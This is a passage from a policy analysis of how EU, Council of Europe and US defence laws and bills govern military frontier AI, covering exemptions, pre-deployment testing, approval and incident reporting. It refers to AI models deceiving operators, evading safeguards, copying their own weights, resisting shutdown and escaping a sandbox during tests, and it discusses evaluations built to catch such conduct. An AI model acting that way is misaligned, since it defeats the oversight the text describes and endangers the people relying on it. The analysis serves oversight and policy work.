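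Under Recital 24, the Act also covers a military system if someone uses it "temporarily or permanently for other purposes", such as humanitarian work or law enforcement. The organisation that puts it to the new use must make sure it complies. If a supplier offers a system for both military and civilian purposes from the start, the supplier must make it comply, but the armed forces' own use stays exempt.

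If the ministry lent its cyber model to the police for fraud investigations, the police would have to make it meet whatever the Act requires for that use. They would need records of how the ministry trained and tested the model, but the Act did not require the ministry to keep those records, and the ministry may have classified them.

The exemption covers AI systems but does not mention general-purpose AI models, so it is narrower for companies that develop frontier models. In the Act, a model is a component and a system is the product built around it. Two later paragraphs of Article 2, which exclude scientific research and development before release, mention both systems and models, so the omission of models from this exemption appears deliberate. The European Commission describes a general-purpose model as one that can competently do a wide range of tasks, regardless of how the developer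 places it on the market. A company that sells such a model in the EU should therefore still have to evaluate and secure it, even if one of its customers is an army.

Tuning complicates this. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat further training by the original developer as part of the same model's life cycle. Anyone else who modifies a model becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. Most tuning uses far less. The company in the example would remain responsible for the underlying model, while the targeting system would be exempt. It is much less certain whether the company must also evaluate the classified version, which no civilian can buy. The same paragraph of Article 2 protects member states' powers over national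 security regardless of which body they entrust with the work, and a government could cite that wording to argue that a model a company had tuned at its request is exempt.

The duties on general-purpose models do not apply to the ministry's own model, because they fall on providers that place models on the market and the ministry never does so. The ministry's use of the resulting system is also exempt.

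### How the EU exemption grew

The Commission's first draft had a narrower exemption. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2022), a civil-society organisation, quoted the draft as excluding systems "exclusively developed or used for military purposes" where the use fell within the EU's common foreign and security policy. ECNL objected that nobody had defined "military purposes". The treaty provisions the Commission relied on mention operations with military implications and military assets, but do not define the term.

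The AI Act's national-security exception was added later. In Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), Plixavra Vogiatzoglou traces its wording to a dispute between governments and the EU's Court of Justice. In a 2020 case brought by La Quadrature du Net, the court held that the national-security exception to EU law covers only purely governmental activity, and that EU law applies when a state imposes duties on private companies in a field that EU law touches. Member states responded in 2021 by trying to put a broader exception, covering public and private bodies, into a planned regulation on electronic privacy. Almost the same words were added to the AI Act in the final stage of negotiations.

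Governments have a respectable legal argument for keeping military and national security systems outside the EU AI Act. Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. Recital 24 of the Act cites that article, along with the operational needs of national security work and the national rules that already apply to it. The recital also states that public international law is the more appropriate framework for lethal force and other military uses of AI.

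The argument from international law is persuasive for the use of force but not for most frontier safety duties. The law of armed conflict governs whom an army may attack and how, but it has no specific rules on protecting model weights or testing whether a model deceives its operators. The argument from the treaty is stronger, but it only shows that the EU should not write the rules, and it does not count against member states writing their own.

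### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe (2024), a human-rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, has a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU were among the first to sign it. The treaty's exemptions are a useful comparison because states outside Europe helped negotiate them, although it is not a frontier safety law.

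Article 3 of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence contains three exemptions. Under the second paragraph, a state "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities related to protecting its national security interests, provided it respects international law and its own democratic institutions. The third paragraph exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Under the fourth, "matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention."

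A state may choose to apply the convention to its intelligence agencies, and the convention covers research projects whose testing is dangerous enough, but defence is excluded entirely. The article does not contain the word "exclusively". However, according to the explanatory report, which the Council of Europe (2024) says is not an authoritative interpretation, the national-security clause applies only so far as an activity relates to national security interests. On that reading, the convention would still cover a dual-use system's uses unrelated to national security.

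The drafters took the defence exclusion from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which puts national defence outside the organisation's remit. Babická and Giacomin (2024), in *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, accept that the Council has no authority over military operations or weapons spending, but argue that its human-rights law still applies to defence. The European Convention on Human Rights, for instance, has an article on what states may do in wartime. They also report that the European Commission lobbied for an explicit exclusion of systems developed only for security and defence, to match the AI Act, and that the drafters disregarded many recommendations from civil society and human-rights bodies.

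Negotiators also disagreed about whether the convention should cover private companies. According to media reports that Babická and Giacomin cite, the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Israel wanted to limit it to public authorities and contractors acting for them. The Council's parliamentary assembly, PACE, had always wanted private actors included. Under the compromise, each state decides how to address the risks from private companies and declares its choice. Of the first ten signatories, only Norway had declared by late 2024 that it would apply the convention's principles in full to private companies. The AI Act takes almost the reverse approach, placing its firmest duties for frontier models on companies.

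### The three systems compared

| Rule | Commercial model, 50,000 office users | Version tuned for 60 targeting analysts | Ministry's own cyber model, 25 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 4656, reports by contractors | Yes, if the Secretary designates the model | Yes, on the same condition | No, but the Secretary must tell Congress of incidents the department discovers |
| S. 4656, approval before deployment | No | Yes | Yes |
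| Section 1533, assessment of major systems | Yes, if connected to an important information system | No | No |
| California and New York laws | Yes, for the developer | Partly, for the developer | No |
| EU AI Act | Developer's duties apply; military use is exempt | Duties on the underlying model apply; the targeting system is exempt | No, unless someone puts it to civilian use |
| Council of Europe convention | Depends on each state's approach to companies; defence use is excluded | Defence use is excluded | No |

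Only the approval rule in S. 4656, which is still a bill, clearly applies to both of the dangerous systems. No rule now in force covers the ministry's own model. Few ministries could train a frontier model today, so this gap is narrower in practice than it looks, but a law that covers only purchased models would give an agency a reason to build its own.

Nearly every row has a gap for research. Section 1533, the approval rule in S. 4656, the AI Act and the convention all leave out at least some testing before deployment. Legislators usually exempt research so that scientists can experiment freely, which is sensible for ordinary software, but the 2026 escapes happened during tests. The AI Act's research exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the convention's has an exception for harmful tests, but a developer that believes its sandbox is sealed will not think either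 limit applies to its tests.

### Proposals to narrow the exemptions

The most modest proposal would exempt only systems made for the military. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (European Union, 2024), which sets security rules for digital products, already exempts those "developed or modified exclusively for national security or defence purposes" and those specifically designed to process classified information. An ordinary commercial product therefore stays under the law when an army buys it. If the EU copied this clause into the AI Act, the office model would lose its exemption when the military uses it, while the targeting and cyber models would keep theirs. The change would be easy to administer, but it would add duties mainly for the least dangerous systems.

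Civil-society groups have asked for a stricter approach, in which a government would have to justify each departure from the rules. ECNL (2023) based its position on the European Convention on Human Rights, which treats national security as a possible reason for restricting a right, not as a subject outside the law. A state that restricts privacy or free expression under the convention must have a legal basis and show that the restriction is necessary in a democratic society. The European Court of Human Rights then usually asks whether the restriction is proportionate to a legitimate aim. Babická and Giacomin argue that a blanket exemption for AI is inconsistent with this approach.

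Such a test, applied to frontier safety, would require the ministry to explain why it could not meet a particular duty. It might easily show that it could not publish the cyber model's test results, but it would have much more trouble showing that it could not run the tests. This proposal is the best fit for in-house models because it does not depend on who made the system or how many people use it.

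The human-rights test has two weaknesses. First, someone has to judge the explanation. Babická and Giacomin concede that the court has been inconsistent in how much discretion it gives governments over security, and people cannot challenge a secret system they do not know exists. Second, the test concerns harm to people's rights, and a model that copies its own weights to another server has not yet violated anyone's rights. A frontier safety law would have to say that the duty to justify also covers tests and security measures.

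Keeping the developer's duties on the base model may require no amendment in Europe, because Article 2 already supports that reading and the Commission could confirm it in guidance. In the United States, S. 4656 would have a similar effect, since it would require a covered contractor to report on all its models. A base-model duty would add little burden for the armed forces because the company does the work anyway, but it can't replace tests of the finished system.

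The remaining proposal would end the exemption when a military system is put to civilian use. Babická and Giacomin stress that military technology often finds civilian uses later, sometimes unexpectedly. Recital 24 and the explanatory report to the convention already take this approach, but neither creates a binding duty by itself. A clause in the AI Act's main text could create one, and could also require the ministry to hand over its test records with the system. Frontier models, though, mostly move from companies to armed forces, and a rule about reuse would not cover a system that stays military.

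### Whether anyone will reopen the texts

The governments have hardly changed their response. When the European Commission (2025) proposed that the EU conclude the Council of Europe convention, it restated the exclusions for national security, research and defence without suggesting that any of them needed revision. An EU paper on the position the bloc should take among the convention's parties, available on EU Monitor, repeats that national security is the sole responsibility of each member state.

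The EU also kept the wording of the AI Act's military exemption when it amended Article 2 in 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus. Changing the exemption would now need the support of a large majority of the governments that asked for it, so a change is unlikely in the next few years.

A court could narrow the AI Act's exception on its own. Vogiatzoglou writes that the exception arguably conflicts with the 2020 ruling because it extends to private companies, and that the court's reading of the treaties would prevail over the Act. On that reasoning, the targeting model that a company tuned might come back under EU law, but the ministry's own model would not. The precedent is not an exact match, because the 2020 case concerned orders that forced telecommunications companies to keep their customers' data, whereas a company that sells a model to a ministry does so by choice. Someone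 would also have to bring a suitable case.

Vogiatzoglou expects commercial pressure to limit the exemption anyway, since a developer that sells to both police and intelligence agencies would have to maintain two versions of its product to use the exemption. This argument may hold for border-control software, but it is less convincing for frontier models, because companies already install and adapt separate versions for classified networks.

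American definitions are easier to change, since Congress passes a defence bill every year. Basumallik and colleagues want Congress to ask the Pentagon how it will assess systems that have few users or are still in research, and to consider requiring standards for them in later legislation. One simple amendment would combine the two existing approaches by treating every use on the high-consequence list in S. 4656 as a major system under Section 1533, whatever the number of users. The targeting model and the cyber model would then both need an assessment. Congress would need a separate trigger to cover experiments, perhaps any test in which a frontier model with its usual safeguards turned off can run commands on a network.

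## Testing and approval before deployment

If Congress brought the targeting model and the cyber model under Section 1533, the Pentagon would have to assess both, but officials have until June 2027 to decide what an assessment involves. The bills before Congress are more detailed and specify which officials must approve a system and what evidence they need. Very little of that evidence concerns deception, loss of control or help with weapons of mass destruction, which are the main subjects of a frontier safety evaluation.

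### What current law requires

Congress assigned a temporary cross-functional team, led by the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO), to write the framework. Section 1533 lists members from the armed services, the combatant commands, the Joint Staff and several technology offices. The list does not include the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), who oversees realistic testing of new weapons, but the Secretary of Defense may add other offices.

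The framework must include performance standards, test procedures, security requirements, rules for documenting a model's development, and a check against ethical principles. The team must match the depth of each assessment to the risk of the intended use and create a process for approving particular uses. The Secretary must then assess every major system. A system counts as major only if it has at least 500 users.

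Congress did not require the department to act on a bad result, so it could withdraw a system that did badly, restrict it or keep using it. Many systems will also be in use long before anyone assesses them. By June 2026, 1.5 million Pentagon workers were using GenAI.mil, the department's platform for commercial models, according to *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026). The department has until 1 January 2028 to finish its assessments, so a platform like GenAI.mil will be assessed years after deployment.

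The Pentagon had to set up the team by 1 June 2026 and must name lead organisations for different functions by 1 January 2027. It does not appear to have announced the team, and Section 1533 does not require an announcement. The Pentagon must brief the congressional defence committees within 30 days of completing each step. Because only completed steps require a briefing, Congress may not learn of a missed deadline unless it asks.

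ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) requires another body, the committee named in its title, to plan for AI systems more advanced than any that now exist. The deputy secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, and the second-ranking officers of the armed services sit on it. It must write a policy on evaluation and risk, and a strategy that considers how people could override an advanced system, but it will not test or approve systems itself.

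Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own, and Basumallik and colleagues calculated that it might meet only three or four times before its report is due on 31 January 2027. In March, Senator Jim Banks wrote to Hegseth about the committee's importance for competition with China, according to his office's *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026). The deputy secretary must publish the unclassified part of the report, so if it arrives on time, outsiders should learn something in early 2027 about how the Pentagon intends to evaluate future models.

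The intelligence agencies have a separate rule. Section 6603, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*, requires their Chief AI Officer to set testing standards "in proportion to risk". The standards must cover performance, safety, lawfulness, trustworthiness and several other qualities across common uses of AI. The officer must also set standards for a secure computing environment where agencies can test models before buying them. That is the right time to test, because an agency can still decide not to buy. But Congress set no deadline, did not expressly require agencies to test before buying, and did not forbid them to buy a model that fails. The section's examples of common uses are machine translation, object detection and object recognition. These are narrow tasks with fairly clear right answers, and methods for testing them would help little in testing an agent that plans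 its own work on a classified network.

### The existing review of autonomous weapons

The strictest approval process now in force covers autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09. A weapon normally needs approval from the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs before formal development. It needs approval again before deployment, with the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replacing the one for Research and Engineering. Any of these officials can stop a weapon unless the deputy secretary grants a waiver. Requiring several signatures prevents an official who wants the technology from approving it alone.

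The review is about how people use force. Its central standard is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that the department has never clearly defined, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Basumallik and colleagues, citing an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, explain that a person can meet the standard without approving each shot, by assessing the surroundings and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself.

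In NSPM-11, Trump ordered an update to the directive by 3 September. Hegseth must also review the directive every year. Public sources do not make clear whether he has issued the update. Congress should know if he has, because the defence act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Pentagon to brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change.

The House Armed Services Committee's version of the FY2027 defence bill would require another update within a year of enactment, including procedures to identify the commanders or operators who authorise, supervise and end a use of force. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems* describes a further House amendment, which covers AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force. The targeting model fits that description, although it is not a weapon. The amendment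 would require the Pentagon to update its policy on such systems, but the policy might not require the same signatures as the weapons review.

### Approval under the Gillibrand bill

S. 4656 would extend senior approval beyond weapons. Within 180 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to create a process for designating high-consequence uses, including the five mandatory categories. An official at the level of Under Secretary or above, or the Vice Chairman, would then have to determine in writing that each application satisfies eight minimum requirements:

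- realistic testing of performance, reliability and resilience, under attack where feasible
- legal and policy review
- a record of the intended missions, known limitations and ways the system can fail
- clear procedures for operators to override the system or turn it off
- fallback plans in case it fails or behaves abnormally
- logs good enough for an investigation
- continuous monitoring after deployment
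- suitable training and doctrine

This list is sensible, and most of it would apply equally well to a frontier model and a missile. But the official only has to ensure that the department "has completed" these steps "as appropriate to the application". The bill sets no minimum score, so an official could approve a system that had performed badly, as long as the tests were good enough to show how badly. A reasonable military argument for that freedom is that the alternative may be worse. The bill would also produce a written decision by a senior official to take the risk, which Section 1533 would not.

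At least 15 days before an application is deployed, the Secretary would have to tell the Armed Services Committees its purpose, its test results and who is accountable for it. The committees could ask questions but could not block the deployment. The notice requirement would apply only to the first deployment of a "category" of application. If lethal targeting counts as one category, the Pentagon might notify Congress about its first targeting tool and then deploy others without notice.

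The bill also has no rule on new versions. An official could approve the targeting system with one model inside it, and the supplier could replace that model a month later. Monitoring might reveal a change in behaviour, but only after the new model had begun to recommend targets.

### The Coons-Reed bill and the Senate committee's text

Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced S. 4707, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, on 8 June. It has had more success than S. 4656 because the Senate Armed Services Committee based part of its FY2027 defence bill on it two days later. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee's text (Section 1647 of *Senate Bill 4784*, 2026) would write the Directive 3000.09 review into law and add testing criteria.

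The Coons-Reed bill sorts systems into two levels. A weapon is at Level 1 if its failure would pose little or no risk to human life or safety, and at Level 2 if the risk would be moderate or high. Other AI is at Level 2 if it uses legally protected personal or health data, or if its failure would severely affect the department's ability to carry out the AI's intended mission. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a summary from Senator Chris Coons' office, describes the levels as a way to scale human oversight to risk. But in the bill itself, the reviews apply to both levels, and the only specific procedure that depends on the level is a privacy assessment, which is required for non-weapon AI at Level 2.

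The definition of Level 2 is also poorly suited to misalignment. It would cover a personnel chatbot because the chatbot handles private records, but it might not cover an agent that broke into an unrelated network while completing its mission, because the test is the effect on the mission.

The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering would review each system twice. Before prototyping or formal development, the Under Secretary would check that the design allows for human judgment and that the system will act within the time and area its commander intends or else stop. They would also check that it accounts for the risk to people who are not targets, and that there are plans for realistic tests. Before fielding, the Under Secretary would consult the Vice Chairman and verify that operators can use the system properly, that its safety and security features are in place, and that someone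 will monitor it for changes. Lawyers would review the system at both stages.

The two bills differ most in who does the testing. S. 4707 would require DOT&E to ensure that a system works as expected in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy. Its twelve testing duties include testing for cyberattacks, confirming that operators can turn functions on and off, checking that changes have not weakened critical safety features, and studying "unanticipated emergent behavior". But DOT&E would have no express veto. The research chief would make the final decision, whereas the current directive also requires the policy chief and the Vice Chairman to agree.

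Concentrating approval in one official is more concerning because that official, research chief Emil Michael, has a stake in the result as one of the main advocates of faster adoption. His office also houses a "barrier removal SWAT team" that can waive requirements not set by statute, as Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports. In the same speech, Hegseth said that the department now treats barriers in testing and evaluation as "operational risks". The team's powers are a strong argument for putting test requirements in a statute, where it could not waive them, and a good reason not to give the official in charge of the team the final decision on those tests.

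The exceptions in S. 4707 might remove most frontier models from the bill. One covers cyber capabilities that officials reasonably judge to be non-lethal, which would probably exempt the ministry's cyber model. Another covers "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems", which might exempt the targeting model and most office agents. However, a lawyer could reply that the exceptions are for categories of autonomous weapons and that the bill elsewhere covers "artificial intelligence capabilities" in general. The negotiators should settle this, because it determines whether the bill applies to AI generally or only to weapons.

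Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (S. 4682), would set much stricter rules for fewer systems. It would give DOT&E the final decision on weapons that can select and attack targets without human supervision. An independent team would first have to attack each weapon by jamming its signals, feeding it false ones and trying to manipulate it. The department would have to test again after any significant software update, and DOT&E would publish its testing standards within 18 months. The Senate committee added substantial parts of this bill to its own text, according to the Arms Control Association, but it kept the Coons-Reed structure.

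| Rule | Who tests | Who approves | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1533 | The department, under the team's framework | No approver named | No stated consequence |
| Section 6603 | Intelligence agencies | No approver named | No stated consequence |
| Directive 3000.09 | The department | Two Under Secretaries and the Vice Chairman, at each of two stages | Any of them can stop the weapon, unless the deputy secretary waives the review |
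| S. 4656 | The department | One official, at least an Under Secretary or the Vice Chairman | The official may still approve |
| S. 4707 | DOT&E oversees | Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | The Under Secretary can withhold verification, but DOT&E has no express veto |
| S. 4682 | DOT&E, with an independent attack team | DOT&E | The weapon cannot enter service |

### What a frontier evaluation would add

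Most of these rules concern whether a system does its job. Suppose testers gave the ministry's cyber model a practice network to break into. A mission test would measure how many machines it reached, how quickly it worked and how well it coped with defences. A frontier evaluation would also cover unrequested actions. Testers would create situations in which breaking an instruction helped the model succeed, and check whether it left the authorised network, switched off its logs or gave its operators a false account. OpenAI's agents escaped in July while trying to do well on a hacking test, so an examiner who measured only effectiveness could have rated them highly.

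Frontier evaluators also test for abilities that the mission does not need, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or doing AI research without supervision. The second matters because a model that can improve other models could make every earlier test result out of date.

S. 4656 includes all of these dangers in its definition of a reportable incident, which covers deceptive behaviour, evasion of safeguards, new capabilities related to chemical or biological weapons, and automated research towards more powerful AI. None of them appears among the eight requirements for approval. A contractor would have to report such behaviour after discovering it, but would have nothing to report if it never looked. Congress could close this gap by adding the list to the requirements for approval, so that a senior official would have to see test results on each danger before signing.

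In S. 4707, the phrase "unanticipated emergent behavior" is broad enough to include deception, and a determined test office could use it to justify a full frontier evaluation. But the bill describes the analysis of such behaviour as part of assessing performance and reliability, so an office short of time could comply by looking for ordinary malfunctions. The bill is more useful on control because it requires that operators be able to notice unintended behaviour and shut the system down, though it does not require testing whether the model would resist shutdown. Kelly's independent team would look for ways an enemy could manipulate a weapon, which is a different problem from a model that misbehaves on its own.

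The Senate committee's bill has separate sections on security standards for the department's AI agents and on biosecurity requirements for buying AI models, so it may come closer to a frontier evaluation than S. 4707 does. The laws in force are the least specific. The Section 1533 team may add to its framework whatever it thinks appropriate, and Section 6603 mentions safety and trustworthiness, but neither mentions deception, evasion of oversight, biological weapons or automated research.

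An agency would need only the frontier tests relevant to each system. Sixty cleared analysts using a targeting model are unlikely to ask it for help with a pathogen, so it should be tested for deception first. A test for biological expertise makes more sense for a platform with 1.5 million users, a few of whom may be disloyal. Officials would use a hacking test of the cyber model mainly to decide how tightly to contain it.

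### Who would do the testing

The Pentagon is short of people to do this testing. The Senate committee wants to give DOT&E a large new job in the same year that the Pentagon's budget request cut the office's proposed funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. In a May 2025 memorandum, Hegseth had already ordered the office to shrink to 46 people. Unless Congress restores the money, DOT&E would probably have to rely on evidence from the organisations that want to deploy the systems. The committee would also give the planned command for drones and other autonomous systems "some test and evaluation authorities", according to a Senate staff member quoted in Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026). The command's staff would know best how the systems perform in the field, but they would also have the most reason to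 want them quickly.

The CDAO's office has similar trouble. Its Responsible AI Division, which was supposed to build trust in AI through assessment and monitoring, had filled only three of its ten authorised positions in February 2026. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported this figure from an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. The audit, *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October, found that the CDAO provides guidance while the services and agencies carry it out, and that the office struggles with both staffing and coordination. GAO recommended that the CDAO fix the staffing problem. It also suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to act on GAO's earlier AI recommendations, presumably because the Pentagon had not done so.

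The CDAO has also lost some independence. It reported to the deputy secretary until August 2025, when the Pentagon placed it under the research chief. The leader of the Section 1533 team therefore works for the same official who runs the barrier removal team. In February, Kraus (2026) suggested in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that the framework might emphasize safety less than the law's text implies, because the department's strategy accepts more risk. The definition of responsible AI has already moved in that direction. GAO notes that, under the January strategy, it includes using models without usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications.

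Other government agencies could provide some specialist help. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the NSA have roles in classified testing, and a June 2026 executive order provides for voluntary government access to new models 30 days before release. Under Section 1533, the framework must include procedures for accepting other agencies' assessments, so the Pentagon could use CAISI's work and military offices would not each have to repeat the same difficult tests. Early access would also make Hegseth's 30-day deadline for putting new models into use easier to meet, since testers who started 30 days before release would have about two months.

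Because access is voluntary, however, a developer can refuse it, and may be most tempted to do so when it is in a hurry. An agency would still have to test any version it had tuned or connected to secret databases.

Common methods would make it easier for agencies to share testing, because one agency can rely on another's results only if it knows how they were obtained. In NSPM-11, Trump ordered standard testing methods, which were due on 3 October. No public version appears to exist, so it is unclear whether they include tests for deception or only for reliability.

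### The timetable and the pace of new models

Congress passed Section 1533 in December 2025 and gave the Pentagon just over two years to finish its first assessments. A supplier that releases a new model every three months would release about eight in that time. The Pentagon could therefore adopt and retire several of these models without assessing any of them under the framework.

The last stage has the tightest schedule, because the department will have only seven months to assess all its major systems even if the team finishes the framework on its due date. The department reported 378 uses of AI in February 2026, according to GAO. If a quarter of those are major systems, officials would have to finish about three assessments a week, and the number of uses will probably have grown by then. They could keep that pace with a questionnaire, but not with tests that each take a skilled team several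 weeks.

Other changes favour faster approval. Kraus notes that the FY2026 act created an alternative test process for software programmes, intended to "enhance agility". The House Armed Services Committee's list of provisions for the FY2027 bill includes an "Artificial Intelligence Model Rapid Deployment Framework". Faster testing need not be worse, since a yearlong evaluation is of little use if the developer replaces the model after four months.

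The main difficulty is deciding how long an approval should last. Under S. 4707, a verification would stay valid for three years and would also cover any "substantially similar variant". That may suit a missile whose design rarely changes, but it could let a supplier treat each new version of a frontier model as a variant of the last, even though further training can change how a model behaves without changing its name or purpose. The bill requires appropriate new tests after changes, but DOT&E would decide how much testing is enough. Kelly's rule of testing again after every significant update is safer, but it could overwhelm a small test office if Congress extended it from autonomous weapons to all frontier models.

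A workable rule would treat the model separately from the system built around it. CAISI or another central office could run a standard set of frontier tests on each new version and share the results with every agency that uses it. A senior official would need to approve a system again only if the results had become noticeably worse or the agency had given the system new tools, data or authority. S. 4707 already calls for automated testing where feasible, which would make it easier to repeat the tests on each version. Models are most likely to recognise standard tests, so the testers would have to keep changing them. Agencies would also still need the monitoring after deployment that S. 4656 and S. 4707 require.

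## Reporting incidents and dangerous model behaviour

Monitoring a deployed model does little for its other users unless the people monitoring it report what they find. No federal programme yet tracks AI incidents comprehensively, according to the law firm Wiley's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026). Congress is considering three designs for the Pentagon. The House wants a department-wide reporting programme, S. 4656 would place a reporting duty on companies that supply frontier models, and the Senate Armed Services Committee wants a central incident repository. The committee also included a rewritten version of much of that duty in its FY2027 defence bill, so the duty could become law even if S. 4656 never gets a vote.

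The House programme first appeared in May as Section 1501 of a subcommittee draft. In June, the government technology news outlet MeriTalk listed it among the provisions of the full committee's bill. By October the House had passed its bill, while the Senate still had only its committee's version (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). Members were by then trying to reconcile the two, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The wording of Section 1501 may have changed since May, and negotiators could change any of these clauses again.

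### What S. 4656 would make contractors report

Section 5 of the U.S. Senate bill S. 4656 would put a reporting clause into the contracts of companies that supply frontier models. They would have to report seven kinds of incident:

1. theft of model weights or unauthorised access to them, including a model's own attempt to copy them out
2. attempts by a foreign adversary to get at sensitive information or systems, for instance through a compromised employee
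3. a compromise of the software, hardware, cloud services or data used to build or run a model
4. poisoning of training data, or tampering with system prompts, safety filters, monitoring or evaluation tools
5. discovery of a serious vulnerability, backdoor or failure of access controls
6. "materially concerning model behavior"
7. anything else for which the Secretary of Defense decides that prompt notice is necessary

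The category for model behaviour is the closest to frontier safety law. It includes deception, evasion of safeguards, unauthorised autonomous action, a materially greater ability to carry out cyberattacks, capabilities related to chemical or biological weapons, and automated research, either in national security fields or towards more powerful AI. These count as incidents even if nobody is hurt, whereas California's SB 53 counts the theft of weights or a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury.

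Because most new frontier models are better at hacking than their predecessors, a supplier would probably have to report nearly every new model, including unreleased ones. These reports would help government testers, who now get early access only if a developer agrees. But the duty applies only to behaviour that the supplier has not "previously disclosed" to the department. A supplier could say in its first report that its models sometimes deceive users and use AI to speed up their own development, and then argue that it had already disclosed every later case. The Pentagon could prevent this by requiring a new report whenever the behaviour becomes more frequent or more serious.

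A company would have 72 hours from discovery to report stolen weights, foreign intrusion, a supply-chain compromise or tampering. It would have seven days from discovery to report a vulnerability or model behaviour that Pentagon guidance lists or that a reasonable person would think likely to be material. The Secretary would then have seven days to notify the Armed Services Committees, so Congress might wait 10 days to hear of a theft and 14 to hear that a model had deceived its operators. Some incidents fit both categories. For example, a flaw that would let a thief copy the weights is both a vulnerability and a weight-security issue, so a cautious company would report it within 72 hours.

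The bill has two drafting gaps. First, it sets no deadline for the catch-all category, although the Secretary could presumably set one in guidance. Second, the clause on notice to Congress starts the seven-day period when the Secretary receives a report "under subsection (b)". That subsection deals with guidance, and the reporting deadlines are in subsection (c). Most lawyers would treat this as a slip, and changing "(b)" to "(c)" would fix it, but an official who wanted to delay could argue that a contractor's report never starts the period. Even then, the department would have to notify Congress of incidents it discovers itself, because the clause covers those separately.

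A more serious weakness is that reports would go first to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, whose office also works to speed up adoption. The Secretary would then have to forward them to the contracting officer, the CDAO's office, the chief information officer, the acquisition chief, the NSA's AI security centre and Cyber Command, but the bill sets no deadline for this. DOT&E, which might want to retest the system, is not on the list. Section 5 sets no penalty for a late or missing report, so the Pentagon would have to rely on its ordinary remedies for breach of contract.

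### The Senate committee's rewrite

Section 1634 of the U.S. Senate committee's bill, S. 4784, keeps the 72-hour and seven-day periods but changes what triggers them. A large AI contractor, or a contractor that uses a large developer's model, would have 72 hours to report anything that presents an "acute national security risk". This would improve on S. 4656 by giving dangerous model behaviour the same deadline as theft, but only if the risk is acute, and the committee did not define "acute".

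The company would describe less urgent behaviour when it bids for a contract and certify at least every 90 days that the description is still accurate. A model that began to evade its safeguards in some minor way could therefore go unreported for three months. Congress would receive reports only about urgent cases.

The committee dropped biological and chemical capabilities and automated research from the list of concerning behaviour, though a general phrase about other behaviour that could affect national security might still cover them. The committee also added "misalignment" by name to the acute risks that a company must report, and removed the exception for behaviour already disclosed.

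It also corrected the faulty cross-reference but introduced a new problem in the same clause. The Secretary must tell Congress about incidents that the department discovers itself, but the seven days run from the date "the notification was received". Nobody has sent the department a notification in these cases, so the period has no starting date.

### The House programme

Section 1501, in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, is broader and less precise. It would write into law a permanent programme for incidents and vulnerabilities that arise from developing, testing, buying or operating AI within the department. The programme would apply regardless of who built the system, so it would cover the ministry's own cyber model.

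An AI system would cause a "covered AI incident" if it did any of the following:

- caused unintended operational, safety or security harm
- operated outside approved safety, legal or mission guardrails
- materially degraded the performance or reliability of a mission, in real use or in a realistic test
- behaved in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant unintended harm

A "covered AI vulnerability" is an exploitable weakness or systemic issue that could have similar effects. Neither definition mentions deception or model weights. A model that lied to its operators would usually be outside its guardrails, but only if someone had written a guardrail against lying. A company would also not have to report a model's escape from its own laboratory, such as the one at OpenAI in July, unless the model was part of work for the department.

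The Secretary would have to require "prompt" reporting to a designated official, with no fixed deadline. The official would decide whether each incident needed a department-wide, programme-level or local response. A department-wide response would require a written plan of corrective action, and someone would have to confirm that any fixes in the plan were in place "before continued operational use". Neither version of the contractors' duty has a comparable requirement, so under either one the Pentagon could receive a report, forward it, notify Congress and leave the model running.

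The House subcommittee also wanted a way to share logs, system data and information about the model. This sharing would matter most on classified networks, where the agency and the company each hold only part of that information.

### The Senate repository

The Senate committee's repository, in Section 1647, is based on the Coons-Reed bill and would require the Secretary to maintain a central record of incidents involving autonomous weapons and AI capabilities that the department uses. The Arms Control Association describes it as a way to track system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. One of its purposes is to help the department find systemic risks. The clause that creates it does not specify who must report or set a deadline.

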